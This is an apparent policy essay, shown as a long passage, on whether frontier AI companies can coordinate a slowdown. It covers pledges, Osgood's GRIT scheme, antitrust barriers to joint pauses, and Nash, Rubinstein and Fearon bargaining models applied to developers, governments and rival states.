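Every company could make and keep this pledge without any of them slowing down, because if each waits for the others, the condition is never met. By making the pledge, Anthropic tells rivals that it prefers mutual restraint to racing ahead alone. That is useful to know in an assurance game, but some company still has to move first or propose a date. A single holdout near the frontier also releases all the others from the pledge. For this reason, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* called it in June a pledge that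 Anthropic would never have to keep. A weaker condition, such as action by two of the three closest rivals, would be easier to meet but would leave participants more exposed to any company that stayed out.

In late July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The statement did not commit anyone to using the tools to slow down.

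The statement's signatories pointed out that a company can stop its own work but not a rival's. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records the criticism that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. This criticism overlooks the signatories' point, but it has more force against smaller steps that a company could take alone without losing much. The statement may also have increased trust among the companies. Amodei signed it, as did chief scientists and co-founders, so each company could see that influential people at its rivals were worried about the same thing.

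### September's replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the 2023 call for a pause. By the second week of September he was telling staff that OpenAI could adjust its pace, possibly together with other developers, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). OpenAI said it had already paused some internal training for safety reasons.

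Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access much like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an understanding with authoritarian states, including China. A company could take only the first step on its own, and Anthropic committed to it immediately.

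Other AI company leaders replied quickly. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote in a post quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (still called xAI in some reports) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Two days later Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies should first do what they could on their own, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026).

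Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join. He argued that liability and competition already give each company enough reason to be careful, and that any developer neglecting alignment will fall behind (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Meta had delayed its Muse agent to make it more secure, without asking anyone else to do the same. Zuckerberg was describing what Keohane calls harmony, a situation in which nobody needs to cooperate.

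That is plausible for harms that customers notice and courts can trace, but much less so for a catastrophe whose cost exceeds the company's assets, because courts can't collect more than it owns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei himself writes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

Two leading companies asked for restraint and a company further back declined. This is the reverse of the simple leader-and-laggard example of the repeated game, where the leader was reluctant because it minded an open race less. Perhaps the leaders see more danger in their own unreleased models. A slowdown that keeps everyone in the same order is also worth more to the companies at the front. Both explanations fit the public record, and they are hard to tell apart because a sincere leader and a self-interested one would ask for much the same thing.

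### What the companies did next

On 30 November, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. The company would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model in research to make later models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

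OpenAI published its own essay a few hours later. It wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and safeguards that a developer would have to demonstrate before passing each capability threshold. It had also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so that developers might eventually use the same metric.

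Google's conduct is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's endorsement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the campaign for pacing, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept releasing models.

| Company | Response in September | Own steps |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made the proposal | Embedded evaluators; later pretraining; 14-day wait; some models held back from general release |
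| OpenAI | Endorsed it | Promised evaluators; paused some training; halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra; decided to publish perplexity |
| Google | Hassabis endorsed it | Safety talks with OpenAI and Anthropic; no apparent slowdown |
| Meta | Rejected coordination | Earlier delay of its Muse agent; outside evaluators in several areas |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed it | None apparent |

### Osgood's small concessions

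In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood addressed the problem of who moves first between the United States and the Soviet Union. He proposed that one side begin with a small concession, without waiting for a treaty, and called the scheme graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT).

The initiator announces a step in advance, explains that it is part of a policy of reducing tension, and invites a matching step without demanding one. It then carries out the step on schedule, whatever the other side does at first. The step must be one the other side can verify, and small enough that the initiator can still defend itself if the other side does not reciprocate. If the other side responds in kind, the initiator makes a larger concession next. If the other side takes advantage, the initiator responds in proportion and remains open to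 trying again.

Two tit-for-tat players who have both defected will keep punishing each other, and AI companies already in a race are in much the same position.

The usual example is President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev soon said that he was halting production of strategic bombers, and in August the two governments and Britain signed a partial test ban. Kennedy's pledge may have prompted these steps, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the year before and might have led them to act anyway.

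Embedded evaluators fit Osgood's scheme best. Anthropic announced a specific step, committed to it unconditionally and called on governments to require it of others. OpenAI quickly promised the same. The step was also small, because Anthropic gave up some secrecy but not its place in the race.

The slowdowns themselves were less clearly signals or replies to rivals. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed the company's recent decision to delay pretraining for more than a month. Amodei did not present the delay to rivals as a step towards pacing until five weeks later. OpenAI, too, did not describe the competitive disadvantage of its September pause until more than two months afterwards. It had paused some training before Amodei's first essay appeared, so at least part of its restraint was not a reply to him.

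Shared fear might explain both companies' behaviour, as it might have in 1963. The hacking incidents had caused widespread worry, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, had just publicly resigned over the danger. Stronger evidence of reciprocity would be a matching step that a company had no other reason to take, such as a 14-day wait at OpenAI, but OpenAI did not offer one in its November essay.

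Critics often point to the models Anthropic released between its two essays. Osgood's scheme would allow those releases, because the initiator is supposed to keep its strength. Freedom Bunker reports that Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, made a similar defence, telling CNBC that the company had called for "pacing, not pausing".

The number of players is a more serious difficulty. Osgood had two superpowers in mind, and when one matched the other's concession, their relative positions stayed roughly the same. If Anthropic and OpenAI both slow down, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers gain on them. These rivals also have little reason to match the November delay, because its length depends on when Anthropic is satisfied with its own safety work, not on what they do.

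Amodei also relies on a mechanism he calls the Race to the Top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. This works through competition, without an agreement between companies, and probably works best for practices that attract staff without slowing development much, such as using evaluators or publishing safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that stays ahead to improve others' practices also makes them race faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

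### How much time the steps buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the November measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates for Anthropic's 14-day wait and for the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose on every frontier developer.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
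|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The six-week pretraining delay has even less effect. In the model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the training run starts later but with better methods. Amodei acknowledges in his notes to the essay that smaller-scale research will offset part of the delay but by no means all, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A waiting period has more effect because, with every generation, it interrupts the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

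These estimates come from wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Even so, four weeks is a small part of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, but he still welcomes the 14-day wait as practice for a longer one.

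Osgood would recommend a small first step, provided that larger ones follow. But even a small step can be a large sacrifice for the company that takes it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because he measures it against a lead of a few months, while Lifland measures the same six weeks against the arrival of dangerous AI. If both are right, a company could lose much of its lead and give society very little extra time. That would not be worthwhile for a company acting alone, and it is a reason to prefer waiting periods to late starts.

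### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, since Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as exempt safety research. Tech Trenches does accept that something in the schedule probably moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

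Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, WPXI reports, but an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise is therefore weak evidence either that the delay cost the company nothing or that it was a marketing exercise.

Anthropic's main answer is embedded evaluators, which Amodei called the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some. An evaluator inside the company could in principle confirm when a training run started and what researchers used a new model for. There is some evidence that outsiders with access will publish awkward findings, since METR estimated that Anthropic was speeding up after Anthropic invited it to review internal data. But according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

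OpenAI's answer is to publish its perplexity results. These could show rivals roughly how fast its models are improving, if companies use the same measure on the same text. They would reveal little during a pause, because a company that withheld its newest results would look the same as one that had paused.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

US antitrust law makes it hard for the companies to deal with exposure and mistrust in the obvious way, by signing an agreement with dates, inspections and penalties. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they do not consider any justification.

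Agreements to limit output belong to this second group, along with price-fixing. Felstead argues that a joint pause has the form of an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court agreed, the companies would lose without a chance to argue that the pause made anyone safer.

A court might apply the rule of reason instead, but the companies could still lose. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and competitors may not decide otherwise. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had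 never bought anything from them. A company's lawyers would still have to warn of years in court, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

The features that would make a pause work also make it legally riskier. A firm commitment, a duty to notify the others, verification and penalties for cheating all help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A company that slows down alone does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. This may be one reason the steps companies have actually taken are unilateral and easy to reverse, which makes them hard for rivals to rely on.

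Even public encouragement carries some risk. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the others endorsed it (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite the July staff statement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

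Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs' complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just parallel conduct. The plaintiffs rely on a public invitation and a recognisable reply, both of which Osgood's scheme requires. Constantin (2026) observes in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Meta and Microsoft did not publicly accept the proposal to coordinate, and that neither is a defendant. So the law, as it stands, makes it riskier for a company to answer a rival's first move than to stay silent.

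### Proposed remedies

In September, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

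Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulation at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, who did not want a few companies to write the rules while protected by a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

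OpenAI does not think it needs an antitrust exemption to discuss safety with competitors. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Altman wrote that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Several current and former antitrust officials agree that existing law allows some joint safety work.

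Part of this dispute concerns two different activities, sharing safety information and coordinating development or releases. A 2014 policy statement by US antitrust authorities supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, and companies could reasonably treat warnings about dangerous model behaviour in the same way. But the statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains. The article also advises companies to limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information, which would include much of what they need to check one another's pace.

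New guidance could reduce the uncertainty. The US authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Felstead wants the authorities to specify in new guidelines when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. Companies could also ask the Justice Department in advance, through its business-review process, whether it would challenge a specific plan. Neither step would stop a private lawsuit like the one from September.

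Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the problem, find ways to reduce it, and resume work once they meet defined safety thresholds. The legal risk of the scheme depends on what makes developers comply with it.

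| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with one auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | More defensible than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
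| Formal agreement | Developers commit to one another | High; a court might find it illegal per se |
| Legal duty | A statute requires developers to stop at set thresholds | Mostly disappears |

A pause that depends on test results would also divide the burden differently from one that depends on the calendar. The leader usually reaches a dangerous capability first, so it has to stop first, while companies further behind can keep working until their own models reach it. They might prefer this to a general slowdown that leaves everyone in the same order. The leader would like it less, particularly if its rivals can catch up before it fixes the problem.

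In June, Felstead considered a statute the cleanest remedy but the least likely in the near term. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would require testing and a waiting period and create a power to block models that lack adequate safeguards. A company obeying the law is not conspiring with its competitors. A statute would also bind Google and Meta whether or not they wanted to reciprocate, which no pledge by Anthropic or OpenAI can do. It would not bind developers in China.

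## How unequal power divides the gains from agreement

Two developers can both want a slowdown but disagree about its terms, such as whether work should stop on a fixed date or only when a model fails a safety test. Bargaining theorists try to predict the terms two parties will agree on by looking at what each would get without an agreement.

### Splitting what agreement adds

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two rational parties who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. What each gets if they fail to agree is the disagreement point. Nash required four things of a settlement:

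- No other available deal is better for both parties.
- Parties in identical positions gain equally.
- If the parties would choose a deal from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that includes it.
- The result stays the same if one party's payoffs are in different units.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

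Suppose a government and a frontier developer can create 100 units of value by working together on testing, and each would get 20 without an agreement. If the government's share is x, the rule maximises

(x − 20) × (80 − x),

which is largest at x = 50. When the parties can divide a fixed total freely, as in this example, each gets its disagreement payoff and half of whatever is left. The government's share is therefore

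50 + (government's disagreement payoff − developer's disagreement payoff) / 2.

Unequal power enters through the difference in brackets. If the developer would get only 10 without a deal, the government's share rises to 55.

The gains need not be equal when the parties have no common currency. In Nash's example, two people barter books, toys and a knife, and one gains 12 on his own scale of value while the other gains 5 on his. Many AI bargains are closer to barter, since there is no fixed rate for exchanging early access to a model for data centre permits.

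### Gaining from a threat without carrying it out

In Nash's first version of the theory, neither party could affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to cases where threats matter. Each party first commits to what it will do if talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement point.

Suppose the government can credibly threaten sanctions that would leave it with 15 and the developer with 0. Maximising (x − 15) × (100 − x) gives the government 57.5 and the developer 42.5. The government is 7.5 better off than before without imposing any sanctions. Carrying out the threat would reduce the government's payoff by 5 and the developer's by 20, and the government gains half the difference between these losses. A credible threat improves the threatener's terms whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener.

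Coercion can therefore benefit the party using it even in a bargain that both parties sign. The developer prefers 42.5 to nothing, so both parties appear to gain if the deal is compared only with the threatened outcome. The ability to retaliate protects the developer. If the developer could bring the government down to 0 as well, the split would return to 50–50.

A deal can even leave the weaker party worse off than if the two had never met. Mohseni (2026) shows this for humans and AI systems in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, and the result carries over to companies and states. Suppose a small state and a powerful one would each have 45 on their own and can produce 100 together. If the powerful state can threaten an outcome of 40 for itself and 0 for the small one, Nash's rule gives the powerful state 70 and the small one 30. The small state accepts 30 peacefully,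 though it would have had 45 if left alone. In the testing example, the developer stayed well above its original 20 because cooperation created so much value.

### What makes a threat credible

If the developer refuses the deal, the government gets 15 by imposing sanctions and 20 by walking away. It would rather walk away, and the developer can work this out. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) described this as a built-in implausibility of threats, because carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off.

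Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party can make such a threat credible by giving up its freedom to back down. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 could make an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price, with the forfeit, would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Similarly, a government can pass a law that makes a penalty automatic, or leave the decision to an agency that would not be harmed by imposing it.

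A commitment that is easy to reverse will not win large concessions, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). By this standard, an order that a president can revoke the next day is a weak commitment, unless revoking it would be embarrassing.

Repeated dealings give a government another reason to carry out a threat. It loses 5 once by imposing sanctions, but if this makes its next threat believable, it gains 7.5 in the next bargain and each one after. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) finds that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games than in Nash's original setting. The US government's export order of June 2026 probably made later warnings of export controls more believable, whatever it achieved at the time.

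Weaker parties can bind themselves too. Schelling noted that a negotiator who deals with many others can refuse one of them a concession by saying the others would demand it too. A developer that has publicly ruled out a use for all customers can make this argument to a defence ministry. But if the ministry has publicly insisted on unrestricted use, neither side can give way, even when a compromise would suit both.

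Another defence is to keep the threat off the agenda. In Schelling's example, negotiators discussing tariffs on cheese and cars cannot respond to a threat about another tariff if they have no authority to discuss it. A developer would be safer if the officials who negotiate model testing had no say over its export licences.

Separating issues also has a drawback, because a concession on one issue can be traded for a concession on another. Suppose each of two safety projects costs 3, and each is worth 4 to a leading company and 2 to a smaller one. If the projects are negotiated separately, the leader pays for both, because neither is worth its cost to the smaller company. If the leader can credibly refuse to do either unless the smaller company pays for one, the smaller company pays 3 and gets benefits worth 4 from the two projects, while the leader's cost falls from 6 to 3.

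### Who can afford to wait

Nash's rule does not describe how the parties bargain. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled that process as alternating offers in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). One party proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer one period later, with no limit on the number of rounds. Delay makes a share worth less to each party, at a rate set by that party's discount factor, δ.

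Let x be A's share when A proposes, and y be B's share when B proposes. A offers just enough to match what B would get by waiting one period and making its own proposal, so 1 − x = δ_B × y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ_A × x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A × δ_B).

If both discount factors are 0.9, A gets 52.6%, a small advantage from proposing first. If A's is 0.95 and B's is 0.8, A gets 83% when it proposes first and 79% when B does. Being more patient than B raises A's share even though they agree in the first round in every case.

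When offers follow one another quickly, the shares depend only on how fast delay reduces each party's payoff. If a month's delay reduces the value of a deal by 2% for a government and 8% for a developer, the government gets four-fifths. If each party instead loses a fixed amount each month, the party that loses less gets everything if it makes the first offer, even if the difference in losses is tiny.

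A developer with a lead of a few months is poorly placed to wait, particularly if its income comes from selling AI. Google and Meta can cover their expenses with advertising revenue during a long dispute. Governments can usually take their time over permits and licences, but not when their armed forces already depend on a model or an election is close. A dependent state under cyberattack can hardly wait at all. But a leader that expects to pull further ahead can get better terms by waiting, and an agreement made today may not last once its lead has grown.

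Having an alternative partner helps less than Nash's rule might suggest. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) analyzes bargaining in which either party can leave for good after refusing an offer. Suppose a developer and a government are equally patient and would otherwise split 100 units about evenly. If the developer could get 40 from another customer, the split would stay the same, because the developer would not leave a deal worth 50 for one worth 40. Nash's rule would give the developer 70 if that 40 were treated as its disagreement point and the government's were 0. If the developer could get 60 elsewhere, the government would have to offer 60.

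Having other suppliers would have improved the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic only if relying on them was better for the Pentagon than the settlement it could otherwise expect. By contrast, a harm that continues throughout the talks acts like Nash's disagreement point, so a government has a reason to impose a restriction first and negotiate afterwards. This happened with the June export order, which kept Anthropic's models switched off while the two sides worked out a settlement.

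Actual bargaining is less orderly. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties' payoffs during a stalemate depend on how they treat each other. If both are patient enough, many outcomes become possible, including long delays, even though each is fully rational and knows everything about the other. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and could explain the results only by allowing for a tendency to refuse unfair offers. A strong party that demands the full 83% may therefore end up with no deal.

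### Why some peaceful deal should exist

Political scientists use a related model to ask why states fight. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that fighting wastes resources, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome beforehand.

Let A and B dispute something worth 1 to each. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the fight costs A an amount a and B an amount b. Fighting is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A prefers any share x above p − a, and B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − b, which means x must be below p + b. Both therefore prefer a peaceful deal to a fight if A's share lies between

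p − a and p + b.

This bargaining range is a + b wide, so it always exists if fighting is costly. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning, and fighting would cost A 0.1 and B 0.2. A's share could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. Nash's rule would give A 0.75, more than its chance of winning, because fighting would cost B more. If A could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it would demand 0.9.

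Fearon points out that economists explain lawsuits the same way this model explains war, since a settlement saves both sides their legal costs. The model therefore also fits a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, in which each side can estimate its chances in court.

A war between the United States and China would do enormous damage to both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that either would go to war over AI development: both have nuclear weapons, and policymakers may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) as science fiction. The more damage a war would do, the wider the range of deals that both countries would prefer to fighting. But a wider range also gives them more to bargain over, and each may hold out for better terms because it expects the other to be too frightened to fight.

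### Hidden strength

If a mutually preferable deal nearly always exists, something must stop the parties from finding or accepting it. One obstacle is private information. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each would pay $20 to fight for the whole amount. If both know their chances are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, and they can agree on any split that gives each between $30 and $70. But if each is certain of winning, fighting seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

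Two sides that disagree about their relative strength could settle the question by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other. In 1904 most European observers expected Russia to defeat Japan easily, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies. Fearon writes that Japan could not simply announce how good its forces were, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

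A rational party may also knowingly risk a fight. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning and would suffer 0.1 in damage from fighting. A thinks B's damage is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If A demands 0.6, B will certainly accept. If A demands 0.9, B accepts only if its damage would be 0.4. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.4 to A. The larger demand is worth 0.65 to A on average, so A prefers it despite the 50% chance of a fight that both would rather avoid.

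B cannot solve this by saying that it would lose little in a conflict, since it would say so even if that were false. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined party would have too much to lose by sending it. Some of these signals, such as mobilising troops, can themselves lead to war.

AI capabilities are especially easy to hide. A rival cannot easily tell how good an unreleased model is, or how much it is speeding up its developer's research. In a dispute with a government, a developer has reason to say that its model is irreplaceable, and the government has reason to say that a substitute is nearly ready. Proving a capability can also destroy its value. If a state shows a rival which of the rival's computer systems an AI model can break into, the rival can repair them. An evaluator whom both sides trust could confirm that the model had succeeded without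 revealing how. This would help them agree on p, but it would not tell either side how determined the other was.

### A prize for one winner

Bargaining could also fail because the parties cannot divide what they want. Many people see superintelligence as a prize that only one state can win. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites a war game about such a race in which the states that fell behind regularly attacked. The paper argues that mutual restraint would serve every state better, and adds that China might not attack if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race. Optimism on both sides could then keep the peace for a while, but it would also make both less willing to accept a slowdown.

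Fearon doubts that many prizes are indivisible. States can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Even if only one state can build superintelligence first, several states could share the revenue from it, have access to it or veto its military uses.

The parties could in principle hold a lottery for the whole prize. If its odds matched A's 70% chance of winning a fight, the lottery would be worth 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B, while fighting, with the same costs as before, would be worth only 0.6 and 0.1. But the loser might fight anyway, or the winner might use its new power to take back whatever it had promised. This commitment problem would remain even if the parties could divide the prize perfectly.

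Improving the loser's position makes conflict less likely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows this with a simple model in which two states decide whether to mobilise their armies. Raising the payoff of the side that backs down reduces the chance of war. On AI, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly suggests that the United States might avert a preventive war if its adversaries were more confident that it would not trample them.

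A leader who expects to win might still prefer an agreement if the race is dangerous for everyone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that even a state with an 80% chance of winning may have reason to join a treaty. To illustrate with a simplified calculation, let an equal and safe agreement be worth 1 to the leader and winning the race be worth 1.5, while losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. If d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, racing is worth

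0.8 × (1 − d) × 1.5 = 1.2 × (1 − d).

The leader prefers the agreement if it puts the risk d above about 17%. If the laggard offers concessions that raise the agreement's value to 1.1, the threshold falls to about 8%, but a leader who puts the risk at 5% would still race. A dispute about how dangerous AI is can therefore block an agreement, much as a dispute about who is ahead can.

### Why a strong party might bargain without threats

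The testing example assumed that a developer under threat would contribute as much as a willing one. A government that wants to know where a model is dangerous needs effort and candour from people who can easily hold back. Suppose the threat reduces the total value of cooperation from 100 to T. The government's share is then

15 + (T − 15) / 2 = T/2 + 7.5.

If T falls to 85, the government gets 50, the same as it would have had without the threat. If it also has to spend 5 units on inspectors to check the developer's compliance, it gains nothing from the threat once T falls to 95. Such losses seem plausible, since students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment cooperated much less with extortionate programs than with generous ones, though they were playing only for cents.

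The loss is probably greatest when the government wants developers to report bad news. A developer that expects sanctions whenever it reports a dangerous capability has less reason to look for one. The government may see fewer reports and mistake this for better safety.

Other partners also watch how a strong party behaves. Suppose another developer sees the threat and finds new customers abroad, raising its own disagreement payoff from 20 to 35. If the government then bargains with that developer over 100 units, making no threat and with its own disagreement payoff still at 20, it gets 42.5 instead of 50. This loss of 7.5 cancels out what it gained from the first developer. A reputation for carrying out threats makes the next threat more believable, but it also encourages everyone else to prepare for it. How these effects balance depends largely on whether other partners have alternatives.

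These reasons for restraint are much weaker when the strong party only wants something to stop. A developer can switch off a model without being candid about it, so a threat keeps much more of its value when the demand is only to withdraw a product.

They also weaken as the strong party comes to need the weaker one less. In Mohseni's model, the strong party can produce a fraction θ of its full output without the weaker party's help. It produces θ if it keeps all the resources, and 1 − x if it gives the weaker party a share x large enough to sustain that party's contribution. It therefore benefits from the exchange only if x is below 1 − θ.

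Suppose the weaker party needs a share of 0.3 to be as well off as before the two parties met. At θ = 0.6, the strong party would concede up to 0.4, so both can gain. At θ = 0.75, it would concede at most 0.25, so any deal it accepts would leave the weaker party worse off. If the weaker party could impose losses worth a tenth of the strong party's full output, the strong party would concede up to 0.35, and both could gain again.

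Greater capability changes the result only if it makes the strong party more independent, or makes the harm others can do small compared with what the strong party produces. Mohseni assumes both will happen as AI improves, but allows that new tasks for people might keep the strong party dependent. A fixed fine deters a company less as it grows, while a fine set as a percentage of turnover, as under the European Union's Digital Services Act, grows with the company.

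Governments can also become more independent by using several suppliers. A government might be able to replace any one of three leading developers, but not all three at once. Each developer would then have little leverage unless it acted with the others. In the United States, agreeing to refuse the same customer could expose the developers to antitrust liability, as could a joint pause.

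## Why shifts in power undermine agreements

A deal that suits both sides now can fail because one of them will later be stronger. In the simple form of Fearon's model, the two sides' relative strength is fixed, and because conflict is costly, there is always some peaceful deal that both prefer. In AI, relative strength may change within months. A state whose models are about to pull ahead will be able to demand better terms next year, and its rival can foresee this.

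A rising state and its rival would both like to rely on a promise that the rising state won't exploit its new position. But both know the promise will be worthless once that state is dominant, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* from Political Violence at a Glance explains. This commitment problem can lead the declining state to take preventive action, attacking or sabotaging its rival now because it expects the rival to be stronger later.

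This can happen even when neither side is greedy or misinformed. In Fearon's account, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and agree about who is stronger. The rising side would break its word simply because its opponent could no longer punish it.

### When the declining side attacks

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the income from advanced AI. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. If they fight, the winner takes everything permanently, and the declining state loses a one-off amount c. The declining state would win with probability p now, but only with probability p − D from the next period on. As before, δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now.

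For the declining state, fighting now is worth

p / (1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, the rising state will later offer just enough to avoid a fight. From then on the declining state gets only what a fight would be worth by that time:

(p − D) / (1 − δ) − c.

The rising state can offer at most the whole of today's stake today, so waiting is worth no more than

1 + δ × [(p − D) / (1 − δ) − c].

The declining state attacks if fighting now is worth more than this. Rearranging gives

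δD / (1 − δ) > (1 − p) + (1 − δ)c.

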